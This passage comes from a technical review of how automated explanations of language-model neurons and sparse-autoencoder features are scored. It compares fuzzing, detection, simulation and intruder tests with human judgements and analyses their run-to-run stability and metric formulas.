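| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
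| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. The gap between these three scores and the other two is probably too large to be explained by chance.

The paper doesn't specify whether the human raters saw only activating texts, but they probably did. The top rating makes sense only for a text with active tokens, and the team modelled the task on Templeton and colleagues' rubric, which Claude applied only to activating texts.

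If so, the ratings measure recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* makes this argument formally for the common practice of showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The resulting score is the share of those inputs that contain the concept, and no other input affects it. The broad "stop" explanation would get a 4 on every text, while the narrow one, "stop" after "don't", would get a 4 on only 80% of them and average between 3.4 and 3.8. People would then make the same mistake as the automated scores, and the mistake would count as agreement in the correlation.

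Such ratings would also favour fuzzing over detection. Every fuzzing item is an activating text with marked tokens, so the scorer judges much the same material as the human raters. Half of the detection items are non-activating texts, and the scorer's mistakes on these lower the detection score without affecting the human ratings.

A better human test would include inputs of every kind, but it is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether a concept appears in an image, and correlated the answers with the activations of neurons in vision models. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 to test one explanation of one neuron. They therefore showed workers mainly the images that affect the correlation most, and weighted the answers to correct for this choice. This cut the number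 of labels about 30-fold.

The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". Errors at that rate are serious for rare concepts. If a concept appears in only one of 1,000 images, a worker would wrongly report it in about 130 of the others. Even when three workers all report it in an image, the chance that it is there is only about 23%, assuming independent errors. A correct explanation could therefore look poor when people judge it. Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the problem by using Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is.

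### People in the scorer's place

Some studies have people do the scorer's task. For *C²R*, three annotators repeated the explaining and judging on 30 features from Gemma 2 2B, and each made 450 predictions of whether a text activates a feature. GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the human and model scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74. With 15 texts per feature, the 2.7% mismatch averages about 0.4 texts per feature. If most features score high, a mismatch on one text can change their order, so a high match rate doesn't guarantee that people and the model rank features alike.

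In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts used explanations to predict whether features would activate on given passages. Their averaged predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the features actually activated, and were right for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the experts missed an activation. The researchers selected the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores. The results show that high-scoring explanations can be useful to people, but the study had no low-scoring features for comparison.

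Chiaburu and colleagues had people do the image version of simulation. Participants explained two features, then predicted the features' activations on patches of new images. Sixteen people remained after the researchers excluded those with very vague explanations. Across 14 images, the scores of people and the model correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Each data point is an image, so this correlation doesn't show whether people and the model would rank features similarly. The model scored higher than people on both features, with 0.66 against 0.51 for "branches" and 0.88 against 0.63 for "water". Participants took 25 minutes on average to do two features, which helps explain why such studies are small.

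*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found high agreement on a more complex judgement. Its explanations connect what activates a feature with what the feature makes the model more likely to write. Two researchers rated 40 of these explanations without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with a language model's ratings.

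### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose object to requiring an explanation because people may be able to recognise a feature that they can't put into words. Their intruder detection task tests this ability directly. A judge, either a person or a language model, sees five texts of 32 tokens each and has to pick the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The intruder activates other features and has randomly chosen tokens marked. The other four texts activate the feature with similar strength and have the active tokens marked. A feature's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over ten levels of activation strength, and guessing gives 20%.

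Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Their accuracy was 65% on average and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. People mostly scored higher than the model. Paulo and Belrose consider this a good sign because it suggests that models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. The gap also means that a low score from a model is weak evidence that people would find the feature unclear.

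The judge has to be a capable model. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of only 27%, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the human scores. The four larger models' scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores and at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another. The larger models may agree more with one another because they share tendencies that people lack, but the human scores are also noisier. People judged only 10 to 20 items per feature, and an accuracy of 65% on 15 items has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

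On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Each feature had only three to five items, so a single answer could change a score by 20 to 33 points. The two people may have judged the same items, so an unusually easy or hard item would have raised or lowered both scores. They would be unlikely to agree so closely if they had judged different items.

It would be wrong to conclude from the 0.85 that intruder detection is a better score than fuzzing, which had 0.69 with human ratings. Claude and the people did the same intruder task, while the raters in the earlier study did a different task from the fuzzing scorer. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge this difference. Their Pearson correlations with human intruder accuracy on the 56 features allow a closer comparison:

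| Score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by Claude | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing (F1) | 0.69 |
| Detection (F1) | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Fuzzing and detection are at a disadvantage here, because a bad explanation lowers both scores without making the intruder harder for a person to find. As in the rating study, fuzzing agrees with people more closely than detection does. People saw marked tokens in the intruder task, and probably in the rating study too, which would favour fuzzing in both. The evidence also comes from few features and a very small model, and the human judges were the inventors of the task. They knew what such features usually look like, so people without that experience might do worse.

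### What an intruder score can miss

A judge can find the intruder without fully understanding the feature. For the "stop" feature, the judge only needs to notice the same marked word in four texts, and needn't consider "don't" and "won't". This is reasonable if the question is only whether the examples belong together, but it doesn't show that the judge could predict where the feature is active.

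A feature with two unrelated meanings can also score well. Suppose both meanings are equally common. The four activating texts all share a meaning in 1/8 of items, split two and two in 3/8, and split three and one in 1/2. In the first two cases, the intruder is the only text that doesn't share a meaning with another, so a careful judge can identify it. In the third, two texts look out of place and the judge has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75%, which is higher than the human average for real features.

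*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found evidence of such shortcuts in intruder tests on features from a model that predicts protein structures from chains of amino acids. A rule that compared only the types of the marked amino acids found 36.3% of the intruders, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 34.3%. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders whose marked amino acids are of the same type as those in the other examples. For text, the equivalent would be an intruder with "stop" marked in a sentence about a bus.

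They also found that a tight limit on answer length can ruin the score. On features that respond to a single type of amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 17%, below chance, when its answer was limited to 16 tokens, and 97% when the limit was 512. They had no human judges, so it is unclear how much people would rely on the same shortcut.

Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the task to test whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. All five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different level of activation. If features had a single meaning and were either on or off, accuracy would be about 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when it had to find one of the weakest activations among four of the strongest, but only about 13% when it had to find one of the strongest among four of the weakest. Strong and weak activations therefore often look different, and human ratings based on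 a feature's strongest texts may not hold for the rest.

### Example-embedding scoring

Paulo and Belrose also propose a much cheaper score without explanations. It measures whether the embedding vectors of a feature's activating texts are similar to one another. For a new text with vector q, N activating texts with vectors eᵢ⁺ and N non-activating ones with vectors eᵢ⁻, compute

s(q) = (1/N) [Σ cos(q, eᵢ⁺) − Σ cos(q, eᵢ⁻)]

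The score is the AUC from using s to distinguish activating from non-activating texts. It resembles ordinary embedding scoring but uses examples in place of the explanation.

The embedding-based score had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder accuracy. The embedding model is small, at 22 million parameters, and probably does not capture what the marks around active tokens mean, so the score has the same weakness as ordinary embedding scoring on features that depend on a single word. It is better suited to a quick first pass over many features than to judging a single feature.

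### Explanations written by experts

People can also write the explanations. In 2023, OpenAI found that people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did. Paulo and colleagues later compared explainers and found that a person's explanations of 100 features scored about as well in fuzzing and detection as the best models' explanations.

Experts did far worse in a 2026 test by Parkhamchuk and Payne. The pair first checked 50 explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for explaining and scoring features, and judged that 19 failed at least one of five criteria. These included covering most activations, setting clear boundaries and mentioning effects on the model's output. The pair then compared explanations of 27 Gemma 2 2B features from Delphi, from an AI agent that could run experiments, and from interpretability researchers who could test prompts and change the feature on Neuronpedia. Claude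 Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and scored those from all three sources.

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne report 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The experts' figure is their detection score, but the other two are averages. The experts score 14 to 16 points lower when all three are compared on the average, and 23 to 27 points lower on detection alone.

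The experts may have written weak explanations. They tried to cover edge cases and weak activations, and a heavily qualified description can be a poor summary of a feature's usual behavior. For one feature, an expert's explanation about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5% in detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that this explanation was accurate in manual tests, but they also set the criteria by which they consider the experts' explanations better.

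Another reading is that the score doesn't reflect what experts value. Delphi explained one feature as the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's explanation also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any text with "so far" fits both explanations, and few random texts contain the other two phrases. A scoring model that applied both explanations literally should have given them similar scores, so the expert's lower score probably comes from how the model handled the longer wording. The experts also trailed Delphi by about 20 points on the five features with the most activation on a single token, which should be the easiest to explain. They almost matched Delphi on embedding, where no model has to apply the explanation as a rule.

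For another feature, the expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55% in detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Detection tests how well an explanation identifies the texts that activate the feature, so an explanation of the feature's effect on the output scores low even if it is right. EleutherAI had warned in 2024 that explanations people find good might need to be scored differently.

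Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence of a ceiling, because many features may have no clean one-sentence explanation. A ceiling could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but not why the experts did so much worse than both. To separate the other two readings, people would have to apply the experts' and Delphi's explanations to the same texts. If people did well with the experts' explanations where Claude Haiku 4.5 failed, the problem would be the scorer.

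## Repeating the scoring with one choice changed

A score that describes a feature should hardly change when a researcher repeats the procedure with other texts or another explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one choice at a time:

| Choice | Versions compared |
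|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (on which the autoencoders were trained), the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, given the same texts |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |

Gemini Flash scored every explanation. Depending on the experiment, the results cover about 160 to 270 features per model.

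### ICC and top-k overlap

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the features' underlying scores, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's score from run to run. The paper counts an ICC of 0.75 or more as good, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and anything lower as poor. A low ICC can mean that each feature's score varies a lot between runs, or that the features' scores are so close together that even small variations reorder them.

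Researchers often want only the highest-scoring features, so the team also compared the tops of the rankings. If A and B are the k best features in two runs, their Jaccard overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two top-ten lists that share five features have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. Two random top-k lists drawn from N features would have an overlap of about k/(2N − k), which is 0.02 for ten features out of 250. The paper divides the observed overlap by this value and calls the result the lift, so chance would give a lift of 1.

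### Stable across wordings, unstable across texts

The table gives the ICCs, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
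| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Apart from fuzzing, the scores are fairly stable when the texts stay the same but become unstable when they change. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia-160M was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, but it fell to 0.46 for purity.

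The ICCs of 0.86 and 0.93 for wording show that simulation is not very sensitive to phrasing. Simulation might still rank features differently on new texts, because a feature that happens to get easy texts benefits under all four wordings, and that luck is included in the ICC as if it were a lasting property of the feature.

The explanations changed less than the scores. On Pythia-160M, explanations from different draws had an average embedding similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for explanations from different explainers, yet the scores were much less stable across draws. Checking that two runs produce similar explanations therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

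Changing the corpus is a special case because a feature may really behave differently on another kind of text. One feature responded to bacteria and infections on the Pile and to computer viruses in GitHub code. Van der Ben and colleagues doubt that such differences explain most of the instability, since simulation rankings disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

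The score can also hold steady while the explanation changes completely. On the Pile, Gemini Flash described one Apertus feature as headings and titles; on Wikipedia, as the attribution of statements; and on GitHub, as assembly language. The feature's simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82. Either the feature does different things in different corpora, or the test gives high scores to very different explanations.

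### Steady averages, changing rankings

Averages reveal little of this. Average detection on Pythia-160M was between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, although the ICC was only 0.15. The top tens changed a good deal too. Converted back from lifts, the numbers of features that two top tens shared on Pythia-160M were roughly:

| Top tens from | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
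| Two draws, on average | fewer than 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Two explainers | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Two wordings | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

By chance, two top tens would share about one feature in every second pair.

Detection has an ICC of 0.75 across explainers, but the two explainers' top tens share only one feature, probably because of ties. The test uses yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so scores move in steps of 0.05 and many features get the same score. A small change in scores can then replace most of the top ten without changing the overall order much.

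### A shift shared by all features

The rule that averages stay steady has a large exception. The table shows the average simulation score in each of the five draws:

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

An average over more than 150 features shouldn't change this much by chance, least of all in the same direction in two unrelated models. Something must have shifted the scores of nearly all the features together. For example, the random seed might have picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of texts. All the averages are also well below the 0.67 to 0.75 that the same Pythia autoencoder reached on the Pile in the other experiments, so something besides the random choice of texts probably differed too.

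This affects how to read the negative ICCs. For draws, the paper uses a one-way ICC, which it estimates from k runs as

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) MSW)

MSB is k times the variance of the features' average scores, and MSW is the average variance of a feature's scores around its own average. A shift that all features share raises MSW but doesn't change MSB. If the features were identical and their scores varied only because of the shift, MSB would be zero and the ICC would be −0.25 with five draws.

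A shift shared by all the scores in a run can make a one-way ICC negative without changing the ranking, so the paper's negative values don't necessarily mean that its rankings are less consistent than chance, as it interprets them. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* also rejects the "worse than chance" reading for negative ICCs between two AI raters. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) calls the one-way ICC "invalid and misleading" when runs differ systematically. A consistency ICC avoids this problem because it excludes shared shifts.

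Van der Ben and colleagues don't report a consistency ICC, but one can estimate it from their averages, standard deviations and one-way ICCs. For simulation, it is about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. For purity, it is about 0.12 and 0.01, respectively. The conclusion that these scores rank features unreliably across draws therefore still holds after the correction.

The paper's most striking example is less convincing. One Pythia feature received nearly the same explanation in every draw, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Four of its five scores were within 0.09 of the average for all features in the same draw, so only the 0.73 was peculiar to this feature.

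The instability may also be specific to this version of simulation. The paper describes a prediction for each token, but its published prompt has the scorer give one number per text, and a correlation over a few texts is much noisier than one over hundreds of tokens. The simulation scores in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* agreed much better between two sets of texts, and they came from a scorer that made a prediction for every token.

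### Is fuzzing the least reliable score?

The paper concludes that detection is the most stable score and that fuzzing is unreliable under every variation. But across draws, fuzzing has the highest ICC of the four scores on both models, while detection's values, 0.18 and 0.07, are far below the paper's threshold of 0.5. Detection is the most stable when the corpus or the explainer changes, so the conclusion is fair as a comparison, but it doesn't justify trusting a single run.

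Average fuzzing scores were also only 0.51 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues measured a median of 0.76 on Gemma 2 9B. When a scorer does little better than guess, differences between features are mostly noise, so the ICC will be low however good fuzzing is as a method. In the draw experiment, detection scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06 across features, about as much as a single text contributes to a score. A test with more texts could well have separated the features better.

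### Pipeline against autoencoder

For its headline claim, that the pipeline matters more than the autoencoder, the paper splits the variance of the scores into parts. It models each score as a sum of independent effects:

score = μ + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + architecture

Each factor's share is its variance divided by the total variance. The published table adds a share for wording but omits the one for features, so its percentages are shares of the variance that remains when features are excluded. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounts for 50% of that remaining variance, the corpus for 38%, the explainer for 5%, the wording for 4% and the architecture for 2%.

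The shares for the pipeline and for the autoencoders measure different things. The pipeline experiments score the same features in every run, so the variance includes every change in an individual feature's score. Different autoencoders have different features, so comparing them can show only a difference between average scores. Calculating the variance components in this way from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs reproduces all five shares for simulation on Pythia-160M to within four percentage points. Individual scores usually change much more than averages do, so the pipeline was almost certain to have the larger share.

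Average scores, however, can depend on the architecture about as much as on the corpus, at least for simulation. On Pythia-160M, average simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three architectures and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora. Readers still can't tell which autoencoder is better by comparing such averages from two papers that use different corpora.

The autoencoders may also be similar. On each model, all three were trained on the same layer and had similar numbers of features, and the study included no autoencoder known to be bad. Scoring with a fixed pipeline can detect large differences. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for autoencoder features and 0.62 for neurons this way, even after keeping only the 32 most active neurons at each token.

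On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK design averaged 0.70 for detection, and the other two averaged 0.62. The paper describes all differences between architectures on this model as small, but this one is about 0.7 standard deviations if the groups were of similar size, which is a medium to large effect. The same BatchTopK autoencoder averaged only 0.62 in the explainer experiment, with the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The gap may therefore come from some other difference in the set-up, such as how many activating texts a feature needed to qualify.

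### How noise limits agreement between scores

Unstable scores can't agree closely with each other, unless they share their errors. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula for independent errors:

r = r_true √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the correlation between two scores, r_true is what that correlation would be without noise, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the scores' reliabilities, for which the ICC can be used. Since r_true is at most 1, two scores that each have a reliability of 0.5 can't correlate above 0.5, even if they measure the same quality.

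Across draws on Pythia-160M, detection and fuzzing have ICCs of 0.18 and 0.35, which puts the limit at 0.25. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the same two scores on Gemma 2 9B. Their test used about ten times as many texts per feature. A test m times as long has a reliability of

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 10, the reliabilities rise to 0.68 and 0.84, and the limit rises to 0.76. The larger test could therefore explain the whole difference. This calculation is rough because the studies used different models and prompts, and each new draw changed the explanation as well as the texts.

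Shared errors are the other possibility. Measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it, as *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out. If the errors of the two scores correlate at r_error, the formula becomes

r = r_true √(ρ₁ρ₂) + r_error √((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂))

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 and errors that correlate at 0.8, their observed correlation is 0.7, with 0.3 coming from the true values and 0.4 from the errors. This is higher than both the true correlation and 0.5, the highest correlation expected if the errors were independent. Computing both scores on the same texts can produce such shared errors, and using a separate set of texts for each score would remove them.

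### Which texts the explainer reads

The draw experiment took all its texts from a feature's strongest activations. When Paulo and colleagues drew texts from the whole range of activation strengths instead, median scores rose only slightly (by 0.04 in fuzzing), but single features could change a lot in either direction. The table adds the fuzzing scores of the two features described at the start:

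| Feature | Explanation from the strongest texts | Explanation from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| "Buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Food and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Across all the features, explanations written from the most strongly activating texts were better at rejecting non-activating texts, which partly made up for their poorer fit to weakly activating ones. Paulo and colleagues criticise the common practice of using the most strongly activating texts both to write explanations and to score them. It made little difference whether they drew texts at random from the whole range of activation strengths or took equal numbers from each level.

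The number of texts mattered less than where they came from. Going from 10 to 40 texts raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and going to 60 raised it no further. Puri and colleagues found a similar pattern for autoencoder features, where clarity rose from 0.56 with 5 texts to 0.60 with 50. Adding worked examples to the explainer's prompt helped more, raising clarity from 0.53 with no examples to 0.61 with 20.

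### Another model as scorer

Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, but others have varied it. Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same explanations and report these medians:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Changing the scorer from the 70B to the 8B version of Llama lowers the fuzzing score by 0.06, a larger effect than choosing between strongly activating texts and texts from the whole activation range. If two papers use different scorers, a reader could easily mistake this effect for a difference between their autoencoders.

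Puri and colleagues looked at the individual ratings behind responsiveness and purity. They took GPT-4o as the standard and counted how often other models gave a text the same rating, from 0 (concept absent) to 2 (clearly present):

| Scorer | Texts GPT-4o rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 45% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 15% | 86% |
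| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 22% | 21% |

They conclude that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably not good enough. The weak agreement on partly present concepts does limited harm, because the framework discards texts rated 1. Even a low rate of disagreement about absent concepts could matter, because GPT-4o rated 243,233 texts 0 and only 19,716 texts 2, meaning that the concept was clearly present. GPT-4o mini disagreed on 7% of the zeros, or about 16,000 texts, which is nearly as many as GPT-4o rated 2. If GPT-4o mini rated many of these texts 2, they would distort purity. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the table measures agreement with GPT-4o, not accuracy.

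Newer models from the same family agree fairly well on whole features. In *C²R*, GPT-5 repeated GPT-5-mini's judgements on 128 features per autoencoder. The two models' scores had a correlation between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on how the autoencoder was trained. If both models judged the same texts, the chance selection of those texts could shift both scores the same way and count as agreement, as with the paraphrases.

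### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own pipeline before they interpret its scores. Researchers run the pipeline several times and vary only one factor, by default the random draw, because it is the easiest to repeat and often the least stable. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lift of the top-k overlap is at least 2.

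The lift threshold is lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature have a lift of 2.6. The ICC is the harder test, and none of the four scores passed it across draws on either model. Researchers who run the check should also report a consistency ICC, so that a shift common to all features isn't mistaken for a change in their ranking. According to the paper, passing is only a minimum condition. For example, repeated runs can't expose a cue that gives away the answers in every run, because it adds no variance.

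The accompanying checklist asks papers to report:

- the name, size and domain of the corpus
- the number of activating texts and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

It has no entry for the scorer, although Paulo et al. and Puri et al. both found that the choice of scorer affects the results. It also has no entry for the number or source of the non-activating texts used in the test, which largely determine whether an overly broad explanation gets a high score.

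## Testing the formulas where the right answer is known

Two scores can disagree about a feature because the language model misapplied the explanation, the texts were unrepresentative, or the formulas treat the same answers differently. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng isolated the effect of the formulas by testing 18 metrics on parts of neural networks whose correct explanations they already knew, mostly using true labels instead of a model's answers.

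### One form for many scores

The team describes each evaluation as a comparison of two lists, each with one entry per text, token or image. The first list holds the unit's activations, and the second records how much the concept is present in each input, according to people, existing labels or a model. A metric then turns the two lists into a score. In simulation, the second list holds the predicted activations and the metric is correlation. In detection, the second list holds yes-or-no answers and the metric is accuracy or balanced accuracy.

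Some metrics give a different score if the two lists swap roles. AUC, as used in surprisal and embedding scoring, measures how well the explanation predicts whether the unit is active. FADE's clarity and responsiveness measure how well the activation predicts the concept, which the paper calls inverse AUC.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard overlap between the texts that activate the unit and those that fit the explanation. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision used for purity, but with texts ranked by how well they fit the explanation. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation computed without subtracting the means.

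### Removing and adding labels

The missing-labels test simulates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting each correct positive label with probability one half. The extra-labels test simulates an explanation that is too broad by adding positive labels at random until the number of positives doubles. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases.

For a simulated unit that is active on one text in 1,000 and matches its concept perfectly, every metric below starts at 1 and changes to:

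| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The extra labels barely lower balanced accuracy because they fall on a tiny share of the inactive texts. If the unit is active on a share γ of the texts, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)). The drop is 0.056 for a unit active on one text in ten and 0.0005 for a unit active on one text in 1,000. The same doubling lowers F1 by a third at any frequency.

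The team then ran both tests on real units from image models and GPT-2. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over eight settings:

| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
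| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units, both real and simulated, and only the top five pass. The averages combine settings with very different results. When labels were added, balanced accuracy fell for every unit trained on bird attributes, each of which occurs in at least 5% of the images, but less than 10% of the time for GPT-2 units that predict particular tokens.

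These percentages depend on the threshold of 0.001. In one image model, balanced accuracy detected added labels for 23% of units at that threshold, but for nearly all of them at 0.0001. So it does penalise a broad explanation, but the penalty can be far smaller than the noise in a real detection score.

Spearman correlation fails both tests, but this result may not apply to autoencoder features. The paper's definition gives tied values different ranks. The usual definition gives them their average rank, which makes Spearman correlation equal to Pearson correlation on yes-or-no data. The difference matters for features because their activations are tied at exactly zero on most tokens.

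### A feature active on 10 of 10,000 texts

Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts. A broad explanation fits those 10 and 100 others, while a narrow one fits only 5 of the 10. A scorer that applies both explanations without error gives these results:

| Metric | Broad explanation | Narrow explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.9995 |
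| AUC | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.71 |

For AUC, the broad explanation ranks each active text above 9,890 of the 9,990 inactive ones and ties with the other 100, so the score is (9,890 + 50) / 9,990. The correlation comes from the same counts:

r = (10 × 9,890 − 100 × 0) / √(110 × 9,890 × 10 × 9,990) ≈ 0.30

The broad explanation scores higher on recall and AUC, and the narrow one scores higher on the other four metrics. The scorer and its answers are the same in every row.

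Two formulas can also rank the same pair of features in opposite orders. The rare feature with the broad explanation above has an AUC of 0.995 and an F1 of 0.17. A more common feature, active on one text in ten, has an AUC of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.67 if its explanation fits every active text and an equal number of inactive ones. AUC ranks the rare feature first, although its explanation fits ten inactive texts for every active one. Some of the disagreement between scoring methods therefore comes from how their formulas treat rare features, and a better language model would not remove it.

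Detection gives much the same result as AUC. If the test combines the 10 active texts with 100 random inactive ones, the broad explanation produces one false positive on average, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.99. In about 36% of such tests there are no false positives, so the explanation gets a perfect score.

Changing the formula alone doesn't solve this problem. With 10 true positives and one false positive, F1 is 0.95 on the sample, compared with 0.17 on the full collection, because the sample contains too few inactive texts. Researchers can correct for that by counting each random text about 100 times. The corrected F1 is 0.17 if the sample contains one false positive, but 1.0 if it contains none. Estimating the number of false positives to within about 20% would take around 2,500 random texts. At the Llama prices Paulo and colleagues used, running detection on 100,000 features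 would cost about $14,700 with 2,500 texts per feature, compared with $588 with 100 texts per feature.

Top-and-random sampling has a similar effect on correlation. If a sample consists of the 10 active texts and 10 random ones, it has about a 90% chance of containing none of the 100 false matches, in which case the correlation is 1.0 instead of 0.30. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* offers this effect as the reason Huang, Geiger and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI's simulation had rated highly.

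Generated texts cause the opposite problem. Some control texts may also express the concept, but the test counts them as texts without it, so labels are missing from the start. Metrics such as inverse AUC hardly react to missing labels, so this problem has little effect on them, but they also can't detect a narrow explanation. The team suggests combining metrics with opposite weaknesses. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed both tests on simulated units but narrowly missed the 90% mark in one of the two real settings tried.

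### Picking the right concept from a list

The team also checked whether each metric ranks a unit's correct concept above incorrect ones. They scored every pair of unit and concept with each metric, then used AUPRC to measure how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation had the highest average over ten settings, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC itself (0.84) and F1 (0.81). AUC averaged 0.77 and recall 0.67.

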